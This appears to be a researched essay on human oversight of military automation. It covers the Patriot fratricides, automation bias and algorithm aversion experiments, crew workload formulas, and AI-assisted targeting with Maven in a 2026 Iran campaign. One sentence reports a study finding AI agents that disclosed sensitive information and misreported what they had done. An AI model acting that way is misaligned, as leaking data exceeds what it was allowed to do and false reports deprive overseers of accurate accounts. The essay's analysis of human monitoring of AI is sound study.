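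In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode that let crew in different parts of the ship take over the steering. The crew then lost track of which station controlled the thrust of which propeller. Touch screens had replaced the mechanical throttles, whose position a sailor can feel. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that this design made the operators' errors more likely. The Navy had not consulted its own human factors engineers when it modernized the controls. It eventually changed the equipment.

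The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers and held nobody to account for the software. But it also surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, and in 2019 it announced that it would add physical throttles. So punishing a crew does not always prevent a redesign. Ding still objects that he found no evidence that sailors would take part in the redesign.

### The Patriot shootdowns

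Patriot batteries went to Iraq in 2003 to stop ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Late on March 22, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Tornado's descent met the programmed criteria. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that these criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have.

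The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, and the cockpit instruments might not have shown the fault. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, and the crew could not see the wider airspace. The crew had completed their training, but it had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It covered generic threats rather than Iraqi ones and did not focus on spotting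 false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The British board of inquiry listed contributory factors including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, training, missing communications, the faulty IFF and the planning of air routes. U.S. Central Command put more weight on the IFF failure. It found that the crew had followed procedures and not been negligent, and it disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

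Clearing the crew does not fit a simple account of the military blaming operators, but it didn't fix the software. The published British recommendations cover the Tornado's IFF and airspace coordination, and leave liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did about the Patriot. The best evidence for Ding's thesis comes from before the war. Ding cites the analyst Paul Scharre, who writes that operational testers had found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army had neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training.

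Commanders responded to the Tornado's loss by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a missile launched. On April 2 a false ballistic missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to radar interference. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who led the service's study of the shootdowns, says that the tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, homed in on a Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

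In other accounts, people played a more active part. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to Central Command's summary, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, in which an operator approved the computer's recommendation without checking it independently. A reader who believed Hawley's version would redesign the launcher controls, but would probably retrain the operator after believing either of the others. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight, but Central Command later said that no discipline was warranted.

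Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about running Patriot in automatic mode, but the Army reduced its crews' experience and training after the 1991 Gulf War. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, his team's review of the shootdowns found "undisciplined automation", in which designers automate functions without regard for what this leaves people to do. It also found that crews had misused the automation.

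The Army has since added oversight of firing decisions and included similar incidents in its training. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the training was not much longer than before and that the same kinds of error still occurred in operational tests. Brookings reports that crews must now engage aircraft in manual mode but typically engage anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. The manual-mode rule would not have protected the Tornado, because the software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile.

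### What a "hostile" label was worth

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success but found its automatic operation poorly suited to the 2003 Iraq war. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, a ratio the board rounded to 4,000 friendly objects for each hostile one.

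At that ratio, even very accurate software produces mostly false alarms. Suppose it labels every hostile object correctly and wrongly labels 0.1 percent of friendly ones as hostile. Out of 4,001 objects it will flag the one real missile and four friendly aircraft, so a "hostile" label is right 20 percent of the time. The general formula is:

probability that a "hostile" label is right = d / (d + f × R)

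Here d is the share of hostile objects that the software labels hostile, f is the share of friendly objects that it labels hostile, and R is the number of friendly objects for each hostile one. With d = 1, f = 0.001 and R = 4,000, the result is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2.

The developers of such software could truthfully say that it correctly identifies 99.9 percent of friendly aircraft. But the crew fires only at objects labeled "hostile", and four out of five of those are friendly. The developers would have to cut false alarms to about one in 36,000 friendly objects for the label to be right 90 percent of the time. In a heavy missile attack with one friendly aircraft for each missile, however, the label would be right 99.9 percent of the time with no change to the software. The board noted that Patriot's automatic protocol would be needed in such an attack. Training crews to trust the system can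 therefore be good preparation for a heavy missile attack and still lead them to shoot down friendly aircraft in a war where enemy missiles are rare.

The label is still useful evidence, since it raises the chance that an object is hostile from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 5. But firing on the label alone makes sense only if letting a missile through is more than four times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Otherwise the crew needs other evidence, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had one minute and a radio relay to get it.

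A second battery can provide that evidence if its errors are independent. If two batteries with the same error rates independently label an object hostile, the probability that it is hostile rises to 99.6 percent. If the same fault affects both, the probability stays at 20 percent. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, two batteries reported the same "missile", and Central Command found that this made the operators more confident. But Ding reports one explanation in which Patriot radars produced the false tracks when they worked close together and followed the same aircraft. If that is correct, the second report added little evidence that the missile was real.

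The 0.1 percent is an illustration, not a measurement of Patriot. The batteries fired at nine real missiles and two friendly aircraft, so about 82 percent of their targets were hostile. That percentage includes only the labels that a person or the automatic mode acted on. A CBS reporter's account in the AI Incident Database describes false tracks in a command post and a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, running in and shouting at the operators not to shoot. The number of friendly objects is also uncertain. The Defense Science Board estimated that 60 batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small error rate could lead to a shootdown.

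The physicist Theodore Postol made a similar argument within weeks of the accidents. He told the Los Angeles Times, in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, that with the Iraqi air force grounded, there was never a reason to fire at an airplane. But the crews could not apply that reasoning, because their screens showed the airplanes as missiles.

### The "50 percent" estimate

GAO's *Effectiveness of U.S. Forces Can Be Increased Through Improved Weapon System Design* (1981) is often cited for the claim that human error causes half of all weapon failures, which seems to support the view that people are the weak part, but the auditors relied on interviews and two studies rather than measuring this themselves. The studies, one by the Defense Department and one by a contractor, estimated that human error accounted for "at least 50 percent" of failures of major systems. The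 conclusions of the same chapter broadened this, stating that poor human reliability "may cause over 50 percent of all weapon system failures". The Christian Science Monitor's *GAO* repeated the broader version.

GAO itself wrote that nobody could accurately estimate the share of failures due to human error from the failure reports of the time. Its "failures" were mostly breakdowns rather than accidents, and its "human error" included mistakes by maintenance crews. GAO even listed inadequate tools and equipment among the main types of error. The figure is also not a human error probability, which would require a count of the opportunities for error.

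The auditors were arguing for better design. On two Navy aircraft programs, they found that poor displays and controls had caused many deficiencies that the services had identified as operator errors. They also described an antitank weapon whose normal operator could not keep still long enough to guide the missile.

They also noticed the opposite bias in routine records. When a person's mistake broke a part, the services usually attributed the failure to the hardware, because the mistake was often harder to report than the broken part. A program office that relied on those records would therefore undercount human error, whereas relying on accident inquiries might lead it to overcount. It could not easily learn from either source which design features had made the errors likely.

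### How far the argument holds

Some of the errors were the fault of the operators and their commanders. On the Vincennes, the officer directing the ship's weapons was reportedly uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen, and the captain had pursued Iranian gunboats aggressively. The McCain's bridge crew were badly fatigued and undertrained on the navigation system. Ding accepts all this, but his theory is hard to refute because he can usually trace such failings to the design as well. For instance, he points out that poor manuals would have hampered even a good crew. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* puts more weight on the organization. It contrasts the Army's approach to automation with the Navy's, and uses Patriot to show how an organization can build in automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

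The choice of cases also favors the thesis. The waterfall model was the usual way to develop military software, so almost any accident of the period would have involved a system built that way. To find out how much the model raises the risk, Ding would need to count the waterfall systems that ran for years without an accident. His cases are all American, which he attributes to his access to archives and interviewees.

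Ding's only comparison is the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the Air Force flew out more than 120,000 people. It scheduled the flights with software from Kessel Run, its in-house software unit, which develops tools in short cycles with frequent user feedback. When the number of flights overloaded the planning tool, the team fixed it within 12 hours, testing changes in a copy while liaison officers relayed the planners' needs. Ding contrasts this with the program Kessel Run replaced, which had little contact with users even ten years after setting its requirements.

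This shows that close contact with users can speed up repairs. But it was a single operation, and a scheduling error might have left a plane without a tanker, which is less serious than shooting down an airliner. Ding himself doubts that continuous updates suit nuclear command and control. The IVAS headset is a counterexample to any simple version of the theory, because soldiers tried it repeatedly and it still did badly in operational testing. The cases establish that known design faults reached crews and that official inquiries sometimes overlooked them, but not how often this happens.

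Ding expects the lessons to apply to AI because AI is also software that contractors develop for military users. The base-rate formula applies whether a "hostile" label comes from written rules or a trained model. For the targeting aid, R might be the number of tractors and friendly trucks for each enemy vehicle, and it would change whenever the unit moved. The problem of shared errors also carries over. Two command posts running the same model on similar pictures will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

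The British board could say that Patriot's criteria were too broad for Iraq, and an engineer could then narrow them. A trained model has no list of criteria to edit, so its developers would have to retrain it on pictures like the one it got wrong and then measure f again. To explain a wrong box after an accident, investigators would need the version of the model that was running at the time, its input and probably its training data. Unless the contract requires the developers to keep all of these, the investigators may have little to examine except the soldier's actions.

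## How people fail when they work with machine-learning systems

Researchers can study how people respond to a wrong box without waiting for an accident, by planting errors in a machine's advice and counting how often people follow it. Most of them want to see calibrated reliance, which means using a system where it performs well and not where it performs badly. A soldier with the targeting aid can fail at this by confirming a box on a tractor or rejecting one on a tank, and the remedy depends on why the soldier made the error.

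### From cause to error

One cause is a wrong mental model. Suppose the soldier believes that the software reports low confidence whenever it sees something unfamiliar. Many classifiers can't do this. They calculate a raw score for each label they know and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

percentage for a label = 100 × e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all labels)

If a model scores an object 2 for tank, 1 for truck and 0.1 for tractor, the scores convert to 66, 24 and 10 percent. A haystack that resembles none of the three might score −6, −7 and −7.9, and it would get the same percentages because only the differences between scores count. The screen shows "tank, 66 percent", and the soldier takes this for a fairly good identification and confirms it. Developers can hide every box below 70 percent, but then the soldier has to know that an empty screen can mean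 "unsure" as well as "nothing there".

A soldier may not know the conditions in which a system stops working. If the developers trained the model on summer pictures and the unit moves north in December, snow changes the outlines of vehicles, but the software keeps drawing boxes around them and showing the same confidence scores. After months of seeing it succeed, the soldier has no reason to check more carefully. People may also take more risks with equipment they believe to be safe. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, cite drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the car in front, but note that later research found the link between safety measures and risk-taking less clear-cut. A unit that trusts its targeting aid might likewise start using it in riskier conditions, such as at night.

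In automation bias, the soldier could see that the box is wrong but confirms it anyway. After hundreds of correct boxes, checking seems pointless, so the soldier looks at each picture more briefly and eventually only at the label. Researchers call it an error of commission when someone follows wrong advice, and an error of omission when someone misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. People can also stop checking out of habit when a machine works badly. In a 2026 opinion article for Military Times, the engineer Mikey Dickerson describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that often stopped with poorly explained error messages. Operators got used to pressing P to proceed, up to hundreds of times a day, and kept doing so during real malfunctions. Six patients received overdoses, and three died.

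Under-use often starts with a visible mistake. The soldier sees the software label a combine harvester as a tank, decides that it can't recognize vehicles, and begins rejecting correct labels as well. The one error is easier to remember than the 50 tanks the software identified correctly. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, give the Vincennes as an example, because Aegis had correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. But the altitude indicator was missing, so the crew may have overlooked some of the evidence rather than distrusted it.

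A person who monitors a machine can also lose situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening and what will probably happen next. If the software does the searching, the soldier no longer has to remember which vehicles are where, and their attention drifts to other work. When the software fails, the soldier has to work out what is happening before acting. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested this with simulated weapon release. People responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found the target and left the release to them than when the computer did everything. *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* reports that occupants' eyelids drooped by about 1.4 millimeters more under high automation, which is indirect evidence that they may have relaxed.

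Manual skill fades more slowly. A soldier who could once tell two tanks apart by their road wheels stops practicing, and after a year can't do it even with full attention. The soldier then can't take over when the software breaks down or check it properly when it works, because both jobs need the same skill. Two-hour experiments can't measure this loss, so it is harder to study than the other failures.

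### What more automation does to recovery

Human factors researchers measure the "degree of automation" by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree rises when a machine takes over a later stage or does more within a stage. Software that highlights moving objects has a low degree, software that recommends which vehicle to hit has a higher one, and software that also fires has the highest of the three.

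Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues write in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that a higher degree of automation helps people while the machine works and hurts them more when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Onnasch. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the machine by how automated they were and by how well people performed with them, then calculated how well the two rankings matched, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

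| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The workload result fell just short of statistical significance. The trade-off was steeper in six experiments comparing machines that only analyze information with machines that also choose an action. The correlation in those six was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery, although the second figure must come from very few experiments, since only nine of the 18 measured recovery. The targeting aid comes close to choosing an action when it ranks its boxes by priority.

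These correlations show the direction of a relationship but not its size. The rankings recorded whether differences were statistically significant, so a program manager can't use them to determine whether recovery takes two seconds longer or two minutes longer. The participants were students in all but four of the experiments.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the effect with professional operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The operators used a computerized procedure system manually or at one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not worsen their handling of faults, and their situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

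Wickens and his colleagues objected that the failure in the study was a plant valve that did not close, not a fault in the automation. The procedure system kept working, and a working assistant may well help people deal with a broken valve. They also pointed out that the study did not measure routine performance, had only eight crews in each condition, and found that operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their conclusion in a response, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). The objection about the valve seems right, because the model predicts what happens when the automation itself fails. But Wickens and his colleagues concede that the 2014 analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and that how far the effect applies there is an open question.

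A newer experiment supports part of the model. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students controlled simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft that might collide and left the decision to the student. For the others, it changed an aircraft's altitude automatically. In both groups the software missed the same six of 30 conflicts. Students with the more automated version took about 12 seconds longer to resolve those conflicts, but they did not miss significantly more of them. A 12-second delay might not matter in air traffic control, but it is longer than the time limit in the targeting aid's requirement.

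Students in the experiment were less likely to catch a conflict the software had missed if their workload was higher than their own average, which complicates the usual advice to keep people busy. They caught more of the software's failures when they trusted it more than usual, whereas an earlier study by the same group had linked rising trust to slower recovery.

In some tasks the person should do less. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from a carrier, the Navy tells the pilot to keep both hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn (2025) uses this case in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* to argue that putting a person in control is not a safeguard in itself. The argument is convincing for a launch, which engineers can describe precisely and test thousands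 of times, but less so for vehicle recognition, where the opponent chooses the camouflage.

### Experiments on reliance in military tasks

In the largest experiment with a military task, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, randomly right or wrong, from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

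People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias leveled off among those who knew the most. A short introductory course could therefore leave soldiers more prone to over-rely on AI than no course would. The result for the most knowledgeable group is uncertain, however, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

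In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey group.

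Those percentages are low partly because Kahn and colleagues divided the errors by all trials with AI advice, including trials in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. They also fitted a statistical model that used only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores. In that model, the rate is 8.3 percent for cadets (plus or minus about four points) and 18.2 percent for the public. Even these figures probably understate the bias, because they include participants whose first answer was already wrong and who therefore had no right answer to abandon.

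The high rate of algorithm aversion in the same experiment is doubtful. The apparent rate at which participants rejected correct advice was 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. According to the paper, these figures cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and an AI adviser in four rounds out of nine, would produce about 524 trials whether or not the AI contradicted the cadet, and the paper counts 516. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who chose "hostile", was told "hostile" and kept the answer would then count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

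The difference in automation bias is more believable, but its cause is unclear. Cadets learn about AI and military decisions, and they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the young public. But the cadets had also identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52 percent for the public. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the public had good reason to take advice. The difference remained after adjustment for practice scores, but the public had also taken the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and with much less exposure to AI. Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training made the difference.

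*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested a close replica of an AI decision aid used in targeting on 2,015 serving members of the Israeli military. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. West Point cadets, by contrast, had treated the AI and the human analyst about the same. The stakes may explain the difference, since the cadets were identifying an aircraft in a survey and the Israelis were considering a strike that might kill civilians.

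A soldier should demand more evidence when a wrong decision would do more harm, as with Patriot's "hostile" label, so caution about such a strike is not necessarily a bias. Caution becomes a bias if the soldier demands more evidence from the AI than from an equally accurate human analyst. One reader commented under Schneier's post that participants in a study may be more careful than a tired crew in a war. A general reluctance to approve strikes also can't show whether people would stop the strikes that should be stopped.

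There is less evidence on language models than on systems that label pictures. The West Point cadets whom Defense One (2026) describes as less likely to trust "a mistaken chatbot" saw scripted advice with an AI label, not output from a chatbot. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial with real software at the Army's staff college, which compared a staff of 14 students with two students using AI agents to analyze a mission. Measuring reliance in such a trial would require planting errors in the agents' work and counting how many the two students corrected. In the CIA's journal, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026) warns that intelligence analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative. This is plausible, but the article does not test it.

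### Explanations and confidence displays

A common proposal is to have the software explain its advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested this with 131 students in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). Each student chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. Software recommended a vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. For half of the missions, it also showed how it had calculated each vehicle's score, including the weather and other conditions it used.

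With the explanation, students accepted 91 percent of correct recommendations, up from about 86 percent. They also decided faster and reported less workload. But the explanation made no real difference to how often they rejected wrong recommendations (73 percent with it, 72 percent without). The explanation displayed the software's mistakes. If the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the graph, and a student could have noticed this by comparing the graph with the map. Many apparently took the graph as a reason to agree. Tatasciore and colleagues cite another experiment, by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which explanations reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected.

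Half of the students also saw a confidence label with each recommendation. They had been taught, correctly, that "highly confident" meant a 90 percent chance of being right and "somewhat confident" a 60 percent chance. The labels did not improve results overall. When the label was "highly confident," students accepted more correct advice (91 percent, against 87) but caught fewer errors (64 percent, against 74). In an earlier study of aircraft icing, pilots with a continually updated confidence display were less prone to automation bias, but many disagreed with all low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

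Explanations therefore seem to work best against under-use. This fits the Israeli study, in which explanations reduced algorithm aversion. According to its abstract, they also promoted more thoughtful evaluation, but accepting more recommendations improves a soldier's decisions only if the additional ones are mostly right. A program that adds explanations to stop soldiers from confirming wrong boxes should check that soldiers reject more of those boxes.

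### Why better software can make its errors harder to catch

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. When errors are rare, people get little practice in spotting them and little reward for looking. The errors that remain may also be harder to recognize, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first, such as a church labeled as a tank, and leave subtler ones, such as a tractor under a tarpaulin that looks like a tank.

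This does not mean that worse software would be safer. The number of wrong targets that get past the soldier is:

errors that get through = boxes × share of boxes that are wrong × share of wrong boxes the soldier misses

In the earlier example, four of the ten wrong boxes got through. If the developers reduce the wrong boxes to two, only two get through even if the soldier stops checking altogether. The students' results with confidence labels follow the same pattern. Of every 100 recommendations with the lower confidence label, 20 were wrong, compared with five of every 100 with the higher label. The students missed a larger share of the highly confident errors, but only about two per 100 recommendations, compared with five for the less confident advice.

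Failing to check the system's output becomes dangerous when conditions change. If the unit moves into snow and 20 of every 100 boxes are wrong, a soldier who has stopped checking misses all 20, while one who still catches 60 percent of errors misses eight. The soldier may have stopped checking because the system worked well in familiar terrain. A safety case that assumes soldiers will always catch 60 percent of errors, because they did so with an earlier and worse version, will therefore be too optimistic.

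Explanations may not solve this. In another experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, explanations helped people reject wrong advice from a machine they knew to be less reliable, but not from one they knew to be highly reliable. Perhaps people did not examine the explanations closely when they expected the advice to be right.

### The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's statement

The main professional body for this kind of research, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), has more than 3,000 members and has publicly opposed what it sees as a high-level push for untested, immature AI in defense. Its statement *The AI Danger In the Making*, published on March 5, 2026, urges Congress to prohibit AI in defense and other critical applications unless it has safeguards and has passed careful tests. Testers would have to check whether the AI performs accurately in its context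 of use, and whether the people who monitor it can understand its decisions and detect and respond to its errors. The AI would also have to display its current state, its goals and how well it is performing. The society also criticizes the government for punishing the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models.

The society supports its view of the technology partly with 2024 and 2025 studies of invented references, faulty legal research and objects in unusual poses. Models have improved greatly since then, so those error rates are a poor guide to how often current models fail. The society also cites two 2026 papers on AI agents, one of which found agents that disclosed sensitive information and misreported what they had done. For its view of people, the society relies on a 2021 review by the National Academies, a U.S. scientific advisory body.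 The review found decades of research on automation and AI in which people poorly understood what systems were doing, had weak situation awareness, made biased decisions and lost manual skill. Better models do not refute this evidence, since people may check a more accurate model less.

Most of the research on people predates current AI. The 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used older automation. The newer experiments by Griffiths and Tatasciore used software whose errors the researchers chose in advance, and the aircraft surveys used scripted advice. The findings that depend on human attention probably carry over, because people tire of checking a trained model's advice just as they tire of checking rule-based advice. The findings are a weaker guide to mental models, because a scripted adviser fails in a few ways that people can learn, while a trained model can fail in new ways after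 every update.

The society has an interest in the outcome, because its members would do much of the testing that it wants Congress to require. Its proposal is fairly modest, though, since any system that passed the tests would be allowed. But the society does not specify in its statement how many of an AI's errors the operators would have to catch, so its condition is as hard to test as a requirement that a system be "easy to use".

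## How many people a system needs and how long they have to check it

Even an alert soldier who understands the software will miss wrong boxes if boxes arrive faster than anyone can look at them. Whether soldiers can keep up depends partly on manpower, which a program usually has to set years before any soldier has used the system.

### Estimating a crew

Analysts list the tasks the design leaves to people and estimate how often each comes up and how long it takes. They multiply the two to get the hours of work, then divide by the hours one person can work to get the number of people needed. A screen that someone must watch around the clock takes 168 hours a week. If a soldier has 60 hours a week for it after guard duty, training and other chores, the Army needs 2.8 soldiers for that screen, which in practice means three.

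Weekly totals don't show peaks in workload. A soldier may have little to do for 50 minutes and then get thirty boxes, a radio call and an order to move in the next ten. The Army looks for such peaks with IMPRINT, the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool, which simulates a crew at work. An analyst lays out the mission as a network of tasks and enters who does each task, how long it takes, how much that time varies, how often people get it wrong and what happens when they do. The analyst also rates how much each task demands of the eyes, ears, mind, hands and voice. IMPRINT can lengthen the times or lower the accuracy to account for heat, lost sleep or protective clothing.

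IMPRINT then runs the mission many times, drawing a different duration for each task each time. It reports how long the mission takes, how often it succeeds and how each person's workload rises and falls. On one common scale for visual demand, which goes up to 7, inspecting an object counts as 4.0 and reading as 5.9. A soldier who inspects a box while reading a message has a visual load of 9.9, which is above the maximum for a single task. The analyst would then try to separate the two tasks or give one to someone else. With data on how often parts break, IMPRINT can also estimate maintenance hours and, from those, how many mechanics are needed.

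The accuracy of the results depends on inputs that are hard to get for an AI-enabled system. Before a prototype exists, task times come from expert judgment or older equipment. Suppose the analyst enters ten seconds and 90 percent accuracy for checking a box. After a month of mostly correct boxes, soldiers may spend only three seconds on each and miss far more errors because of automation bias. An analyst who updated the time but not the accuracy would see workload fall and might conclude that the crew could handle more drones.

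Programs often promise staff savings before they can measure workload. People account for a large part of a system's lifetime cost, so a smaller crew makes a program look affordable at early reviews, when there is nothing to test yet. The service then plans its recruiting, training and housing around the smaller number, and a program that later needs more people has to request people nobody budgeted for. The Navy planned the Littoral Combat Ship around a core crew of 40 and later had to add 10 sailors because the original crew had too much work.

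### Two formulas for a first check

A program doesn't need a simulation to find out whether a crew can keep up on average:

reviewer utilization = arrival rate × review time / number of reviewers

The share of time that reviewers are busy equals the arrival rate multiplied by the review time, divided by the number of reviewers. The arrival rate is the number of items that come in per minute. Review time is the average number of minutes one person spends on an item, and the number of reviewers counts only those working at the same time.

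Suppose the targeting aid sends one soldier four boxes a minute. At ten seconds a box, the soldier is busy 67 percent of the time. If every box took seventeen seconds, the time it took to reject one when the button was in a submenu, the work would require 113 percent of the soldier's time, and 28 boxes would be waiting after an hour. Adding a second soldier would reduce that to 57 percent of each soldier's time, but moving the button would cost less.

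Utilization has to stay well below 100 percent because boxes tend to arrive in bunches. If boxes arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average wait for a single reviewer is the average review time × utilization / (1 − utilization). When reviews average ten seconds, the average wait is 20 seconds at 67 percent utilization, 90 seconds at 90 percent and more than three minutes at 95 percent. Human factors researchers often use about 70 percent as a planning limit.

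The "fan-out" estimate gives the number of machines that one person can supervise:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to deal with it. If a drone can go 50 seconds without attention and then needs 10 seconds of it, one soldier can supervise six drones, because the other five carry on while the soldier deals with the sixth. If each interaction takes 17 seconds, the result is 3.9, so the soldier can supervise only three. The soldier also has to remember what each drone was looking at. If that adds 5 seconds to the original 10, the soldier can supervise four drones instead of six.

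Fan-out is an upper limit because it leaves the soldier no spare time. It also assumes that the soldier can tell when a machine needs attention. A drone that loses its radio link can set off an alarm, but software that labels a tractor as a tank gives no warning, so the soldier does not know that its neglect time has run out.

### Maven Smart System in the Iran campaign

The United States used AI-assisted targeting on a large scale in Operation Epic Fury, its air campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Central Command did much of this targeting with Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and strike planning on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains how it works. Image-recognition models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in drone and satellite pictures.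 A user selects a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and can order the strike from the same screen. In the Iran campaign, Maven also generated courses of action that included attack routes and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude, to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of operations in Iran. The paper also gives a figure of 5,000 targets in a single day, but this is a claim about what the program can do, taken from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

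If 20 reviewers work all day, they have 20 × 1,440 = 28,800 minutes between them. That allows about 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets and about 6 minutes for each of 5,000. The number 20 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Reviewers working at any moment | Minutes per target at 1,000 a day | Minutes per target at 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 29 | 6 |
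| 100 | 144 | 29 |

These are minutes of one person's work, with no breaks. If an analyst, an imagery specialist, a lawyer and a commander each look at every target, each has about seven of the 29 minutes. Keeping 20 seats filled around the clock would take 56 people working 60 hours a week.

The calculation may also make the first day look more rushed than it was, because planners can review targets before a war starts. The pace was slower over the whole campaign. Kane and Chaudhry count 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day, which would give the same 20 reviewers 84 minutes per strike.

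Public accounts of the campaign do not give the number of people who reviewed targets or the time they spent on each. The figure of 20 matches a series of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with a targeting cell of about 20 people. CSIS quotes an assessment that this cell matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's cell, which drew on more than 2,000 staff. The two numbers may not be comparable, since 20 is the size of a cell and 2,000 seems to include everyone who supported one. The quoted passage also doesn't compare how many wrong targets each cell approved.

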